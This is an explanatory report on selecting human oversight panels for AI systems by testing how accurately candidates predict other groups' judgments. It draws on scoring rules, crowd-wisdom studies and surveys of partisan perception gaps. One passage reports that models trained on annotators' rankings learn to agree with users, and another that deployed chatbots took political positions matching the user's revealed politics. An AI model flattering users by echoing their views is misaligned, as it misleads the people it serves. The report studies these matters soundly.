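# Choosing AI overseers for how accurately they predict other groups' judgments

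## What the proposal is, and the terms needed to judge it

Companies that build AI systems depend on people to judge their systems' output. Crowdworkers rank chatbot answers, paid raters mark conversations as safe or unsafe, and members of the public sometimes help write the rules that a model should follow. This report uses "oversight panel" to mean any group whose judgments help train, evaluate or set limits on an AI system. These panels are tiny compared with the population that uses the system, so someone has to choose their members. A common ideal is a panel that mirrors the population in age, sex, race or politics. This report examines an alternative, which is to test candidates on how well they predict the judgments of groups other than their own and select those who predict best.

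Developers now differ widely in how their chatbots respond when a user asks whether abortion should be legal. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six deployed systems. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT took a position that matched the politics the user had revealed, Google's Gemma took no side with any user, and Anthropic's Claude gave a position to strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time and to almost no one else.

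A developer could instead have the chatbot present both cases. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tried this on abortion and 19 other American disputes. A model wrote one short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence acknowledging reasonable disagreement, and people on both sides said how much they approved of the answer. Averaged over the 20 issues, approval fell by less than 10% compared with an answer written wholly from the reader's own side. On abortion, it fell by 26% among people who think abortion should be illegal in all or most cases. Stray and colleagues attributed the large drops to people disapproving of the other side being included at all.

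Suppose the developer must decide whether that two-paragraph answer is acceptable as a default. It could use a quota panel, whose members fill set demographic shares and give their own judgments. For example, it could recruit 200 Americans who match the country's demographic proportions, ask each whether they approve of the answer, and calculate the approval rate on each side of the abortion question. Alternatively, it could use an accuracy-selected panel of perhaps ten people, of any politics, who have already shown that they can predict how each side reacts to answers like this one. Each member estimates what share of abortion opponents and what share of supporters would approve, and the developer averages the estimates for each side. Even if every member supported legal abortion, this panel could in principle give the right figure for opponents.

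### What panels do and how members get their seats

In training, the panel mostly ranks answers. In the standard method, as Timoneda describes it, a chatbot generates four to nine answers to a prompt, human annotators rank them from best to worst, and the developer trains a second model on those rankings to score answers automatically. The developer then adjusts the chatbot until its answers score highly. Annotators work from a written codebook, but the codebook is full of judgment calls, and the annotators' tastes influence the chatbot. For instance, annotators tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and models trained on their rankings learn to agree with users.

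Safety evaluation looks more like a questionnaire. For the *DICES Dataset* (2023), raters read chatbot conversations and answered 16 or 24 questions about each, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy violations. Their judgments varied considerably. Of 36,400 ratings, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

Panels have also begun to shape written rules. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a series of contested prompts by their own preference. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, and adopted some of the changes that the disagreements suggested. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same participants also rated criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10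 to 10 and could add their own. On universal basic income, for example, participants gave negative scores to any hint that poorer people are lazy.

Many annotators are chosen for convenience. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that many preference judgments come from a very small pool of annotators, sometimes inside the developer's own organization. Recruiting volunteers can also produce a skewed pool. In one effort that drew over 13,000 volunteers working in 35 languages, 89.1% of the annotators identified as male and the median age was 26.

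Quotas are the usual remedy for an unbalanced pool of raters. In a pilot on Amazon's crowdwork platform for *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023), 66% of participants were Democrats and 23% were Republicans. Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues then reserved at least six of the 20 places on every item for each of Democrats, Republicans and Independents. One part of DICES aimed for roughly equal numbers in 12 groups, formed by crossing three age bands with four racial or ethnic categories, and had 123 raters in total, according to *GRASP* (2023). A stricter version borrows sortition, or selection by lot, from citizens' assemblies. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) uses an algorithm that holds a lottery over all the panels that satisfy the quotas, with the odds set so that the least likely candidate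 has as high a chance of selection as the quotas allow.

Developers have selected raters by score before. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that OpenAI screened for annotators who agreed with one another, and that another team relied on a "super group" who agreed closely with experts. The proposal would be new in testing whether people know what an outside group thinks, which is quite different from agreeing with colleagues or experts.

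### Judging for oneself and judging for others

Nearly all the panels above collect first-person judgments, in which people give their own opinion of an item, such as "I find this answer about abortion acceptable." A vicarious judgment is what a person thinks members of another group would say about the same item, such as "Most abortion opponents would not accept it." The target group is the group whose judgment the person predicts.

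The word "vicarious" comes from Weerasooriya and colleagues, who asked raters how offensive they found a YouTube comment and then how offensive people of another political identity would find it. One comment used an expletive in calling for Donald Trump and everyone associated with "the insurrection" to go to prison. Republicans found it offensive and expected Independents to feel the same, but Independents did not.

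That mismatch is a failure of prediction accuracy, which is how close a person's vicarious judgments come to the target group's measured first-person judgments. Suppose 40% of abortion opponents in a survey approve of the two-paragraph answer. A candidate who guessed 45% is off by 5 points, and one who guessed 70% is off by 30. The candidates' own opinions of the answer don't affect their scores.

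The score means little until the tester has fixed both the target group and the question. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example about AI models that also applies to people. Two groups of equal size choose option A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. A predictor who reverses these figures still gets the overall probability of 0.5 right but is wrong by 0.6 about each group. An accuracy test therefore has to score each group separately. The question matters too, because a candidate could accurately predict what opponents think is fair but not what they approve of. Stray and colleagues found that when readers got a balanced answer instead of one from their own side, agreement with "This AI response is fair" fell by at most 2% on average, much less than agreement with "I approve of this AI response".

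Accuracy is also different from agreement among the predictors. In the study of YouTube comments, each political group predicted the reactions of the other two. Weerasooriya and colleagues found that the two predicting groups agreed most closely when Democrats and Independents judged what Republicans would find offensive, but neither predicted Republicans well. A moderation team made up of Democrats and Independents would agree on these judgments and still be consistently wrong. This is an example of shared error, the part of the error that panel members have in common and that averaging their answers does not remove. If all ten members of a panel selected for accuracy overestimate opponents' approval by 20 points, the panel's average will also be 20 points too high.

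Three further terms come from the study of how political groups see each other.

A perception gap is the difference between the share of a group that people believe holds a view and the share that does. If supporters of legal abortion think 60% of opponents want chatbots to refuse to discuss abortion, but 35% do, the gap is 25 points. Researchers also measure this kind of error with average ratings. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans reported their own attitudes to green consumption and estimated those of a typical member of the other party. Democrats underestimated Republicans' support by about one and a half standard deviations, enough to mistake moderate support for opposition. Republicans' error about Democrats was about a quarter of a standard deviation. A large average gap means that an untested panel would predict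 badly, but it doesn't by itself count against the proposal, because a selection test looks for people who predict better than average.

False polarization is the belief that two groups are further apart than they are. For example, someone might think supporters and opponents are 60 points apart on whether the chatbot should answer when they are actually 30 points apart. A person can have large perception gaps without false polarization. Someone who overestimates how much each group favors answering by 20 points is right about the distance between them but would still make a poor panel member.

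A meta-perception is a belief about how another person or group sees you or your group, such as "Abortion opponents think people like me are callous."

### Three abilities that are easy to confuse

Understanding the other side covers at least three talents, and a person may have one without the others.

The panel needs people who can predict how a group judges an item, for example how many abortion opponents would approve of a given answer. This ability differs from accurate meta-perception, which is knowing how the other group sees you. Somebody may wrongly believe that opponents despise them and still predict accurately how opponents rate chatbot answers, because the two beliefs are about different things and may rest on different experience. The two may be connected, since a person who thinks the other side is hateful might expect it to reject any compromise wording, but researchers would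 have to show this.

Stating a group's arguments well enough that its members would take the writer for one of their own is a separate ability. People sometimes call a test of this an ideological Turing test. A practised debater might write a convincing case against abortion without knowing what share of opponents hold that version of it, or that many of them would mark an answer down for giving the other side a paragraph. A pollster might know the shares to within a few points and still argue the case badly. Skill at stating arguments matters a lot for drafting the two-paragraph answer, and it may help on a panel that writes rules. But predicting groups' judgments of items is the skill most relevant to judging how the answer will be received, so evidence about meta-perception or argument-writing can support the proposal only indirectly.

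### The nearest published version

The closest published argument to the proposal is about recruitment costs. In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) define a vicarious annotation as a table with a row for each item and a column for each rater outside the target group. Each cell holds that rater's prediction of how a member of the target group would label the item. Such a table can show whether one group can be trusted to represent another's opinions. If the group can be trusted, they argue, a project can recruit fewer raters from the represented group and still have enough annotations to stand for the population. Otherwise, the project must look for another group that can be trusted or, failing that, recruit from every group.

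They applied this to political affiliation and found that Independents were the most promising stand-ins. They also gave a warning that applies to any version of the idea. Offensive content is sometimes a dog whistle, a coded insult that most people do not notice, so saving money on raters from the targeted group removes the people who would have caught it. They leave open how many raters each group needs on each item before anyone can be confident that the annotations represent the audience fairly.

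Their argument is about whole groups, whereas the proposal selects individuals. Selecting people by group membership would miss any excellent predictors in a group that predicts poorly on average, and would admit the very poor predictors in a group that predicts well. Pandita and colleagues also scored individual raters, but on how far they agreed with other raters, which is the older kind of screening.

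A developer who selects individuals can still choose among several designs. In the pure version, tested predictors replace the quota panel and report only what each target group would say. A mixed version reserves a minimum number of seats for every group and uses the test to choose among candidates within each, which keeps some protection against dog whistles. A developer could also let everyone take part and give the better predictors more weight, or seat different people for different target groups, since someone who predicts evangelical Christians well may be very bad at predicting teenagers. Or a developer could use the test only to decide who qualifies, then let those people give their own judgments. This last design is a much bigger step, because a person can know exactly what abortion opponents think and give it no weight.

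None of these designs specifies what to do when the groups disagree. An accurate panel might predict that 70% of supporters and 40% of opponents would approve of an answer, and the developer would still need a rule for making a decision from those two numbers. Stray and colleagues offer one. The developer first rules out any answer if an alternative would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's, then chooses the remaining answer on which the two sides' approval is closest to equal. This rule would work with predicted approval as well as measured approval, provided the predictions were good.

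### What would have to be true

No one appears to have published a trial of the full proposal, so most of the evidence is indirect. In such a trial, researchers would choose people who accurately predict other groups' judgments, seat them on an AI oversight panel and compare the results with those of a quota panel.

One question is whether accurate predictors exist and whether a test can find them. People must differ enough in prediction accuracy to matter, and the differences must be stable enough that a high score reflects skill more than luck in which items were on the test.

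The other is whether their accuracy lasts on new, high-stakes items. To score candidates, a developer must first survey the target groups on the test items, so it already knows what those groups think and doesn't need a prediction. The panel is useful only on items that nobody has surveyed. The proposal therefore depends on transfer, meaning that accuracy shown on one set of items or groups holds on different ones. A candidate who did well on chatbot answers about abortion and gun control might later have to predict how the same groups would judge an AI agent that moves a patient's money without asking. Many members of those groups may not have formed a view yet, and a panel member who cares about the outcome would have a motive, absent from the test, to skew the prediction towards the outcome they prefer.

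## How prediction accuracy is scored, and when a few good predictors beat a quota

To measure a candidate's accuracy, a developer first polls the target group. It picks a set of items, say 40 chatbot answers on disputed topics, and asks a random sample of the group whether they would reject each one. The share who reject an item is the correct prediction for that item. The proposal therefore still needs the group's members, but as poll respondents instead of panelists. It saves money only if the predictors go on to judge many more items than the poll covers. Opinions also change, so someone has to keep polling to find out whether the panel is still accurate.

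The polls used to score predictions have sampling error. If 30% of a group would reject an item, a poll of 400 members is typically off by about 2 points, and a poll of 25 by about 9. With the smaller poll, a candidate who correctly predicts 30% can appear to be off by 9 points, and one whose error matches the poll's can appear perfect.

Next, the candidates make their predictions. Asking "Out of 100 abortion opponents, how many would reject this answer?" is better than asking "Would they reject it?" because a number gives more information than a yes or no. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, did something similar with small, ambiguous photographs. They asked annotators how probable the most likely labels were and told them to consider how 100 other crowdworkers might respond. Image classifiers trained on answers from about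 six such annotators per picture performed about as well as classifiers trained on single-category labels from 51 people, though each judgment took longer. Labeling photographs is a much easier case than predicting judgments about abortion, since the annotators weren't predicting people unlike themselves.

### From predictions to a score

The simplest score is the mean absolute error. If p is the share a candidate predicts for an item, q is the share the poll found, and there are k items, then

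mean absolute error = (1/k) × Σ |p − q|

If a candidate predicts 45%, 20% and 60% and the poll results are 40%, 30% and 45%, the predictions are off by 5, 10 and 15 points, an average of 10.

Squaring the errors before averaging them penalizes large misses more heavily, and this can change which candidate scores best. Suppose one candidate is off by 10 points on all ten items, and another is exactly right on nine and off by 60 points on the tenth. The second candidate has the lower mean absolute error (6 points versus 10), but the first has the lower mean squared error (0.010 versus 0.036, with errors on a 0-to-1 scale). A developer who worries about disasters should probably prefer the first candidate.

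Squared error also gives the developer a proper scoring rule, which is a rule under which candidates get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. The usual one is the quadratic or Brier score. Pick a random member of the group, let x be 1 if that person rejects the item and 0 if not, and charge the candidate (p − x)². When the true share is q, the expected charge is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

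The last term is the same for every candidate, so the penalty is lowest when p equals q. For questions with more than two possible answers, the developer sums the squared differences over all the answers.

Absolute error has no such guarantee. If the developer scored predictions by |p − x| instead, someone who believed that 30% of the group would reject the item would do best by answering 0%. Comparing predictions with the group's overall share mostly fixes this. But a candidate might be 60% sure that the share is 20% and 40% sure that it is 70%. Under absolute error, its best answer is 20%, which ignores the other possibility. Under squared error, its best answer is the weighted average, 40%.

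### What a good score has to beat

Whether an average error of 10 points is good depends on how accurately someone could predict the group's judgments without knowing anything about the group. Two simple rules are useful for comparison.

One way to predict other people's judgments is to assume that everyone thinks as you do. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) cites a survey in which about half of a sample of undergraduates said they would wear a sign reading "Repent" around campus for a psychology experiment. On average, those students predicted that 61% of others would agree to wear it, while those who refused predicted 30%. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect, although it is reasonable to treat your own judgment as one piece of evidence about people in general. Your judgment is much weaker evidence about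 a group you don't belong to.

The other rule is "every group gives the population average". It requires a general survey but no knowledge of the target group, and on items where groups hardly differ it is almost impossible to beat. A developer can put a candidate's result in these terms:

skill = 1 − (candidate's mean squared error ÷ baseline's mean squared error)

A candidate with zero skill adds nothing to the baseline, and one with negative skill does harm.

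A single score can still mislead because it combines different kinds of error. The psychologist Lee Cronbach identified these while studying tests of "empathy", in which a judge fills in a questionnaire as they think another person would. His 1954 paper, *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, split the judge's squared error into four parts, which are described here for groups instead of individuals. Elevation is the gap between the judge's average prediction and the true average across all groups and answers. Differential elevation is error about which groups reject more answers in general. Stereotype accuracy is error about which answers are rejected more across all groups. Differential accuracy is the remaining error, about which answers a particular group rejects more or less than those averages would suggest.

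This invented example has two groups of equal size and two candidates, Ruth and Omar. The figures show the percentage of people who reject each answer.

| Answer | Opponents, actual | Supporters, actual | Ruth, for both groups | Omar, for opponents | Omar, for supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 40 | 75 | 35 |
| B | 30 | 10 | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| C | 20 | 40 | 30 | 35 | 55 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 10 | 25 | 25 |

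Ruth gives the population average every time. Her mean absolute error is 10 points and Omar's is 15, and her squared error is also lower. But Ruth doesn't know that opponents especially dislike answer A or that supporters especially dislike answer C. Omar knows both but guesses too high. His error is pure elevation, so subtracting 15 from each of his predictions would make them perfect. No such simple correction would help Ruth, because five-sixths of her squared error is in differential accuracy and the rest is in differential elevation. A developer who ranked them on total error would wrongly choose Ruth.

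Cronbach found the same problem in real research. Chowdhry and Newcomb asked group members what percentage of their group would agree with various attitude statements, and leaders estimated more accurately than non-leaders. Cronbach pointed out that the leaders might just have used the right part of the scale. He also discusses a study in which Lorge and Diamond asked judges what proportion of people would pass each item on an ability test. The worst judges' estimates had a correlation of 0.56 with the true figures. That correlation rose to 0.73 after the researchers told them the difficulty of a few items, close to the best judges' 0.77. A developer could likewise show every candidate a few polled items before the test, so that scores depend less on how each candidate uses the scale.

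He also showed that a judge can do harm by exaggerating real differences. Suppose a candidate's beliefs about how groups differ on an item correlate 0.4 with the truth. If the candidate predicts differences as large as the real ones, this part of their squared error is 20% higher than if they had predicted no differences. If they shrink the predicted differences to 40% of the real size, it is 16% lower. Cronbach advised judges with poor information to "treat people as if they were very nearly alike," whereas people prone to false polarization exaggerate the differences between groups.

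Judges can also look reliably good or bad because of a habit, such as always predicting large differences between people, rather than because of insight. In a small data set from Cornell, eight applicants for an interviewing job interviewed one another and predicted each other's answers. How widely a judge spread their predictions was quite consistent from item to item, with a reliability of 0.79, but how well they could tell who would score higher was not, with a reliability of 0.18. Eight people are far too few to settle anything, as Cronbach himself said. His one firm recommendation was to measure the components separately, preferably on two independent sets of items.

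### Ten predictors against a handful of members

If the developer has found ten good predictors, whether they beat a quota panel depends mostly on how many members of the target group are on the panel.

Take an item that 30% of the group would reject. If a quota panel includes n randomly chosen members of the group, the share of them who reject the item has a standard error of

√(0.3 × 0.7 / n) = √(0.21/n)

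With five members, the error is about 20 percentage points. It is this large because each member can only say yes or no.

The ten predictors have two kinds of error. Suppose they all lean the same way by 0.10, and each also has an individual scatter of 0.15 around that shared mistake. Averaging reduces only the scatter, so their typical error is

√(0.10² + 0.15²/10) = √(0.01 + 0.00225) ≈ 0.11

The predictors easily beat five members. They are still very slightly ahead at 17 and lose at 18. Recruiting more predictors would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would still be off by 0.10, which a quota panel matches with 21 members. Reducing the shared error would help a great deal more:

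| Shared error of the ten predictors | Their typical error | Group members needed to beat them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 94 |
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 45 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 18 |
| 0.15 | 0.16 | 9 |
| 0.20 | 0.21 | 5 |

A few good predictors would beat some real quota panels and lose to others. Weerasooriya and colleagues guaranteed each political group at least six of the 20 places on an item, which gives a standard error of about 0.19. The part of DICES that spread 123 raters over 12 groups had about ten in each, for a standard error of about 0.14. Ten predictors with a shared error of 0.10 would be more accurate than either panel. But if a 200-person panel contained 70 abortion opponents, its standard error for that group would be 0.055, and the predictors would be much less accurate. The proposal therefore looks most useful for small groups, since a group that makes up 3% of the population gets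 only six seats out of 200. But most candidates will have met few members of such a group, so their shared error about it may be unusually large.

This calculation favors the quota panel because it assumes that the members are a random sample of their group, which crowdworkers and volunteers are not. Suppose the abortion opponents who sign up for annotation work are more tolerant of chatbots than opponents in general, and only 20% of them would reject the item. The quota panel then has a constant error of 0.10 too, and it would need 72 of these members to beat the predictors.

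Constant errors matter more as the number of items grows. Suppose a developer wants the group's average rejection rate over 100 items, and five newly drawn members judge each one. Their random errors largely cancel, so the error falls from 0.20 on a single item to 0.02 on the average. The predictors' shared error stays at 0.10. (If the same five members judge all 100 items, much less cancels, because the ways those five differ from the group carry over from item to item.) Similarly, when a developer trains a scoring model on thousands of judgments, random mistakes tend to cancel out, but the model reproduces consistent ones.

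A developer can find a constant shared error by comparing the panel's guesses with the poll, and then correct it. If the panel guesses 10 points too high on every test item, the developer subtracts 10. An error that changes with the topic is more dangerous because the same correction can make it worse. If the panel is 10 points too high on abortion but 10 points too low on medical agents, subtracting 10 leaves it 20 points too low on medical agents.

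Large shared errors are common on some kinds of question. In *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, Stafford describes an audience whose average guess for the height of the Eiffel Tower was 344.4 meters, not far from the true 324. But their average guess for the number of Roman emperors was 19.5, when there were 134. Stafford suspects people relied on the famous emperors they could remember. Having money at stake doesn't necessarily prevent such errors. For *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and colleagues had football fans bet more than $20,000 over a season. The crowd leaned towards favorites even though the bets were against point spreads, handicaps meant to even up the two teams.

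*When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) reanalyzed the football data and found that the crowd still did better than the individuals in it, although it wasn't particularly accurate. So a panel can beat its members without being very accurate. Agreement isn't a safe check either. *How wise is the crowd* (Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier) used simulations to show that people whose answers converge tend to be more accurate and more competent, but it assumed those people were independent and unbiased, and raters with a shared error don't meet that assumption.

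### Why the best scorers get worse

In the second half of 2005, the economist Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate member of a *Wall Street Journal* panel of about 50 forecasters. For the first half of 2006, his forecasts of economic growth and inflation ranked 34th and 32nd. In *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012) use his case to show how hard it is to identify a group's best member.

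Sohn may have been just as skilled as before. The top scorer on a test was probably both skilled and lucky, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next one. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If scores on two occasions have a correlation of r, people who average z standard deviations above the mean on one occasion will average r × z standard deviations above it on the other.

Suppose a developer tests 60 candidates and appoints the ten highest scorers. If scores follow a bell curve, those ten will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If test and retest scores correlate at 0.5, their expected advantage on the retest is about 0.75 standard deviations. On new topics, it falls to about 0.45 if scores there correlate at 0.3 with the original test.

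Suppose candidates' average error is 20 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 5, and the ten chosen average 12.5 on the selection test. Their expected error is 16.25 points on a retest and 17.75 on new topics, which is only a little better than candidates picked at random. A developer would be tempted to advertise the 12.5, but should set aside fresh items and report the panel's error on those instead.

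The correlations here are invented, and the case for the proposal depends heavily on the real ones. Forecasting tournaments have measured these correlations for their own kind of question. A longer test would raise the correlation between test and retest by reducing the role of luck. It would raise the correlation with new topics less, because more questions about abortion won't make the test any more similar to questions about medical agents.

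### What research on selected crowds supports

Choosing people by past accuracy often works despite regression to the mean, provided the developer chooses several. Mannes and colleagues compared following the person with the best record, averaging everyone's estimates, and averaging the estimates of a small group of the best performers. They used 40 sets of laboratory estimates of things like temperatures and prices, made by nearly 1,400 people, and about 28,000 forecasts of six American economic indicators.

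In the laboratory data, averaging everyone's answers gave an error 37% below the average person's. Following the one person with the best cumulative record gave an error only 25% below. Small crowds of two to ten people, picked on cumulative record, averaged 42% below. That wasn't reliably different from averaging everyone, though crowds of seven narrowly beat the full average. When the researchers ranked people on only their most recent answer, no small crowd beat the full average. Economists were easier to select. The three with the best results in the latest period had an error 25% below the average economist's, compared with 21% for the full panel. In the version published in 2014, which used simulations and 90 data sets, select crowds of five did well across a wide range of settings.

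Selecting a few good predictors can improve very little on averaging everyone. In an experiment with interest-rate forecasts from 11 economists, averaging all 11 forecasts gave a mean error of 0.48, and the best small-crowd policy, which used six, gave 0.46. Students who could choose any number of economists most often chose two, which was too few, and only 16 of the experiment's 80 participants did better than they would have by averaging all 11 each time.

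Evidence from a much larger crowd is more favorable. In *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* (2014), Goldstein, McAfee and Suri studied fantasy soccer, in which managers pick real footballers and score points when those footballers do well. Each week a manager names one footballer as captain for double points, which the researchers treated as a vote. They ranked 61,635 managers using only earlier seasons, then followed the captain chosen most often each week by the top-ranked managers. The whole crowd's choices earned about 280 points over the season, and a random manager's earned 212. Every crowd made up of the top 10,000 managers or fewer earned more than 300, but only 7% of the top 10,000 did so individually. A manager's past rank and experience explained 21 to 23% of the variation in later scores, so skill affected the results, though luck was also important.

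Goldstein and colleagues also built a model of why a crowd can be too large. In it, the best manager picks the better of two footballers 80% of the time, the 60th 59% and the 100th 54.5%. If the managers vote independently, the majority is most accurate with 61 voters. With thousands, it is less accurate than the best manager alone, because managers who are nearly guessing outvote the more accurate ones.

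All this work relies on conditions that an oversight panel may not meet. The people in it answered the same kind of question repeatedly, and the researchers could check their answers against a true value. Goldstein and colleagues' model also assumes that voters err independently. If all 61 managers had read the same false injury report, a vote among them would not help. Mannes and colleagues note that averaging works best when people's guesses often fall on both sides of the truth, which they call bracketing. If all the candidates overestimate how many abortion opponents would reject an answer, their average will also be too high.

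The studies of select crowds compare a few good estimators with a larger crowd of estimators. A quota panel's members don't estimate their group's judgments. They are a sample of the group, and if the sample is random, its error shrinks towards zero as it grows. So the research supports choosing predictors by past accuracy rather than at random, but it doesn't show that predictors are more accurate than a sample of the group's members.

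### Whether to choose the best individuals or a varied group

Ranking candidates one at a time has another weakness, which is that the ten best individuals may not make the best panel. Suppose two candidates each overestimate a group's rejection rate by 10 points, while two others have larger errors, one 15 points too high and the other 15 points too low. The pair with the better individual scores average out to an error of 10, and the other pair average out to zero. This follows from an identity sometimes called the diversity prediction theorem:

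(panel's average − truth)² = average of members' squared errors − variance of members' predictions

The right-hand side is 100 − 0 for the better individuals and 225 − 225 for the other pair. Davis-Stober and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a more general model, where the best person to add to a crowd is the one whose judgments differ most from everyone else's, even if that person is less skilled than the alternatives. A developer could therefore test combinations of candidates and choose the panel whose average is most accurate. It would need many polled items, because 60 candidates can form billions of different panels of ten, and some will look excellent by luck.

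People often cite a different result in favor of diversity. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, modeled agents that each search for a good solution in their own way. When one gets stuck, a teammate takes over. A team of randomly selected agents outperformed a team of the best individual agents because, in a very large pool, the best agents are nearly copies of each other and get stuck in the same places.

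In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson called Hong and Page's arguments "fundamentally flawed" and a misuse of mathematics. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a later replication and analysis, concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't reliably show when.

The dispute matters less for oversight panels than it might seem. Hong and Page's agents can tell when a teammate has found something better, but people predicting what abortion opponents think can't, because nobody on the panel knows the answer. Their result also concerns variety in search methods, which a panel balanced by age, sex and race may or may not have. The averaging identity is a better guide here, and under it variety helps only if people's errors differ.

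### Using predictions about others to find the truth

Some methods already ask people to predict what others will say, and it would be easy to mistake them for the proposal.

Drazen Prelec of MIT devised the Bayesian truth serum to reward honest answers to questions that nobody can check. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of respondents will give each possible answer. A respondent who chose answer j then scores

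log(x̄ⱼ / ȳⱼ) + α × Σ x̄ₖ log(yₖ / x̄ₖ)

Here x̄ is the share of people who gave a particular answer, ȳ is the geometric average of everyone's predictions of that share, y is the respondent's own prediction, α is a positive weight, and the sum runs over all the answers. The term before the plus sign rewards people whose answer turns out to be more common than the crowd predicted. The sum rewards accurate prediction and works as a proper scoring rule, so a developer could use it on its own to test candidates.

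The "surprisingly popular" rule uses a similar idea to find the right answer. It picks the answer that more people give than the crowd predicted. McCoy and Prelec explain it with two possible states of the world, A and B. In state A, 80% of people see evidence pointing to A. In state B, misleading evidence is so widespread that 70% still do. If the truth is B and everyone votes according to their evidence, the 70% majority is wrong. But people who know both percentages will predict, on average, that about 75% will vote for A. Since only 70% do, B is more popular than predicted, and the rule correctly picks it.

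This rule is useful for facts, but it would be badly misleading as a way to find out what a group thinks. If 30% of abortion opponents reject an answer and everyone expected 20%, rejection is surprisingly popular, so the rule would return "reject" even though 70% of the group accept the answer. The developer wanted to know what share of the group rejects it, which is 30%. These methods use predictions to correct a crowd's answers to a question with one right answer, whereas in the proposal the developer wants to know the named group's answers, whether or not the group is right.

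A panel of predictors could still use such a method internally, because "Would most abortion opponents reject this?" is a question of fact. If most predictors share a misconception about opponents and a few know better, the few may also know that others will get it wrong. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai, 2026) describes a newer method for questions with more than two possible answers, where the surprisingly popular rule isn't guaranteed to work. The newer method combines people's beliefs with some people's estimates of the crowd's average belief, and it beat both majority voting and the older rule in an experiment on the prices of digital collectibles. But people's information must be independent enough for their errors to cancel. Chen and colleagues give politics as an example of where this can fail, because people may all rely on the same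 few noisy news sources.

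## Survey evidence on how wrong people are about other groups

Political surveys provide the largest body of evidence on how common shared errors about other groups are. Researchers ask ordinary people what the other side thinks, then compare the guesses with the other side's own answers. The results describe the people a developer would choose overseers from, before any test of their accuracy.

### What people guess about their opponents' views

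*The Perception Gap* (Yudkin, Hawkins and Dixon, 2019), published by More in Common, a nonprofit that works on political division, reports the survey most like a selection test. The survey covered 2,100 Americans in the week of the 2018 midterm elections. Democrats gave their views on one set of seven statements, and Republicans on another. They then guessed what percentage of the other party's voters agreed with each statement in that party's set. Independents guessed for both parties.

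Only 15% of Democrats agreed that most police are bad people, but Republicans guessed 52%. The table gives this and seven other results, all worded so that a higher figure means a more mainstream view. The last column gives the guesses of the other side's most ideological group, which More in Common calls Progressive Activists on the left and Devoted Conservatives on the right.

| View | True share | Other party's guess | Most ideological opponents' guess |
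|---|---|---|---|
| *Republicans who think that:* | | | |
| Controlled immigration can be good | 85% | 52% | 40% |
| Many Muslims are good Americans | 70% | 41% | 26% |
| Donald Trump is a flawed person | 48% | 47% | 39% |
| Concern about climate change is right | 46% | 44% | 28% |
| *Democrats who:* | | | |
| Deny that most police are bad people | 85% | 48% | 39% |
| Are proud to be American | 82% | 54% | 44% |
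| Oppose completely open borders | 71% | 38% | 29% |
| Oppose abolishing the immigration enforcement agency | 53% | 40% | 34% |

Across all seven statements, Democrats' average guesses about Republicans' views were off by 19 points, and Republicans' average guesses about Democrats' views were off by 27. The two parties guessed about different statements, so this doesn't show that Republicans are worse at guessing. Someone who answered 50% every time would have been off by about 17 points on Republicans' views and 21 on Democrats'. A developer would therefore have gotten more accurate predictions by always answering 50% than by using typical partisans as predictors.

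### What people guess about opponents' reactions

An oversight panel would mostly predict people's reactions to something, such as a chatbot's answer. Jeffrey Lees and Mina Cikara came closer to this in American studies published in 2020, with 4,282 participants. They described political moves that would disadvantage one party, such as renaming a highway after a politician from the other party or changing who draws the voting districts. Some participants rated how much they disliked and opposed such a move by the other party, and how unacceptable they found it. Others predicted how members of the other party would rate the same move if the predictor's own party made it. The predictions were much more negative than the real ratings.

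Ruggeri, Većkalov and colleagues, in *The general fault in our fault lines*, repeated this in 2021 with 5,406 people in 26 countries. They replaced the American parties with whatever division mattered locally, such as governing coalition against opposition. Each country had 15 comparisons, three ratings for each of five moves, and people overestimated the other side's hostility in 89% of all comparisons. When each country's ratings were averaged, only Sudan didn't show the pattern. About a third of the Sudanese participants came through a single nonprofit, and a last-minute wording change had altered the groups, so Sudan isn't strong evidence of an exception.

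A second experiment added 4,801 people in ten countries, bringing the total to 10,207. Ruggeri and colleagues told some of them how the other side had actually rated a move. Those people then thought the other side was less intent on obstruction, and the effect was largest among people whose guesses had been furthest off. The experiment didn't test whether they also became better at predicting how the other side would rate the next item, which a developer would want to know.

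These results cover only part of what a panel would face. The researchers excluded issues that clearly belonged to one side, such as abortion bans in the United States, and people who identified with neither group. Those people may include some of the better predictors. In More in Common's survey, independents were off by 13 points about Republicans and 20 about Democrats, which made them more accurate than either party on the same statements. Pandita and colleagues similarly found that independents were the most promising stand-ins for other raters.

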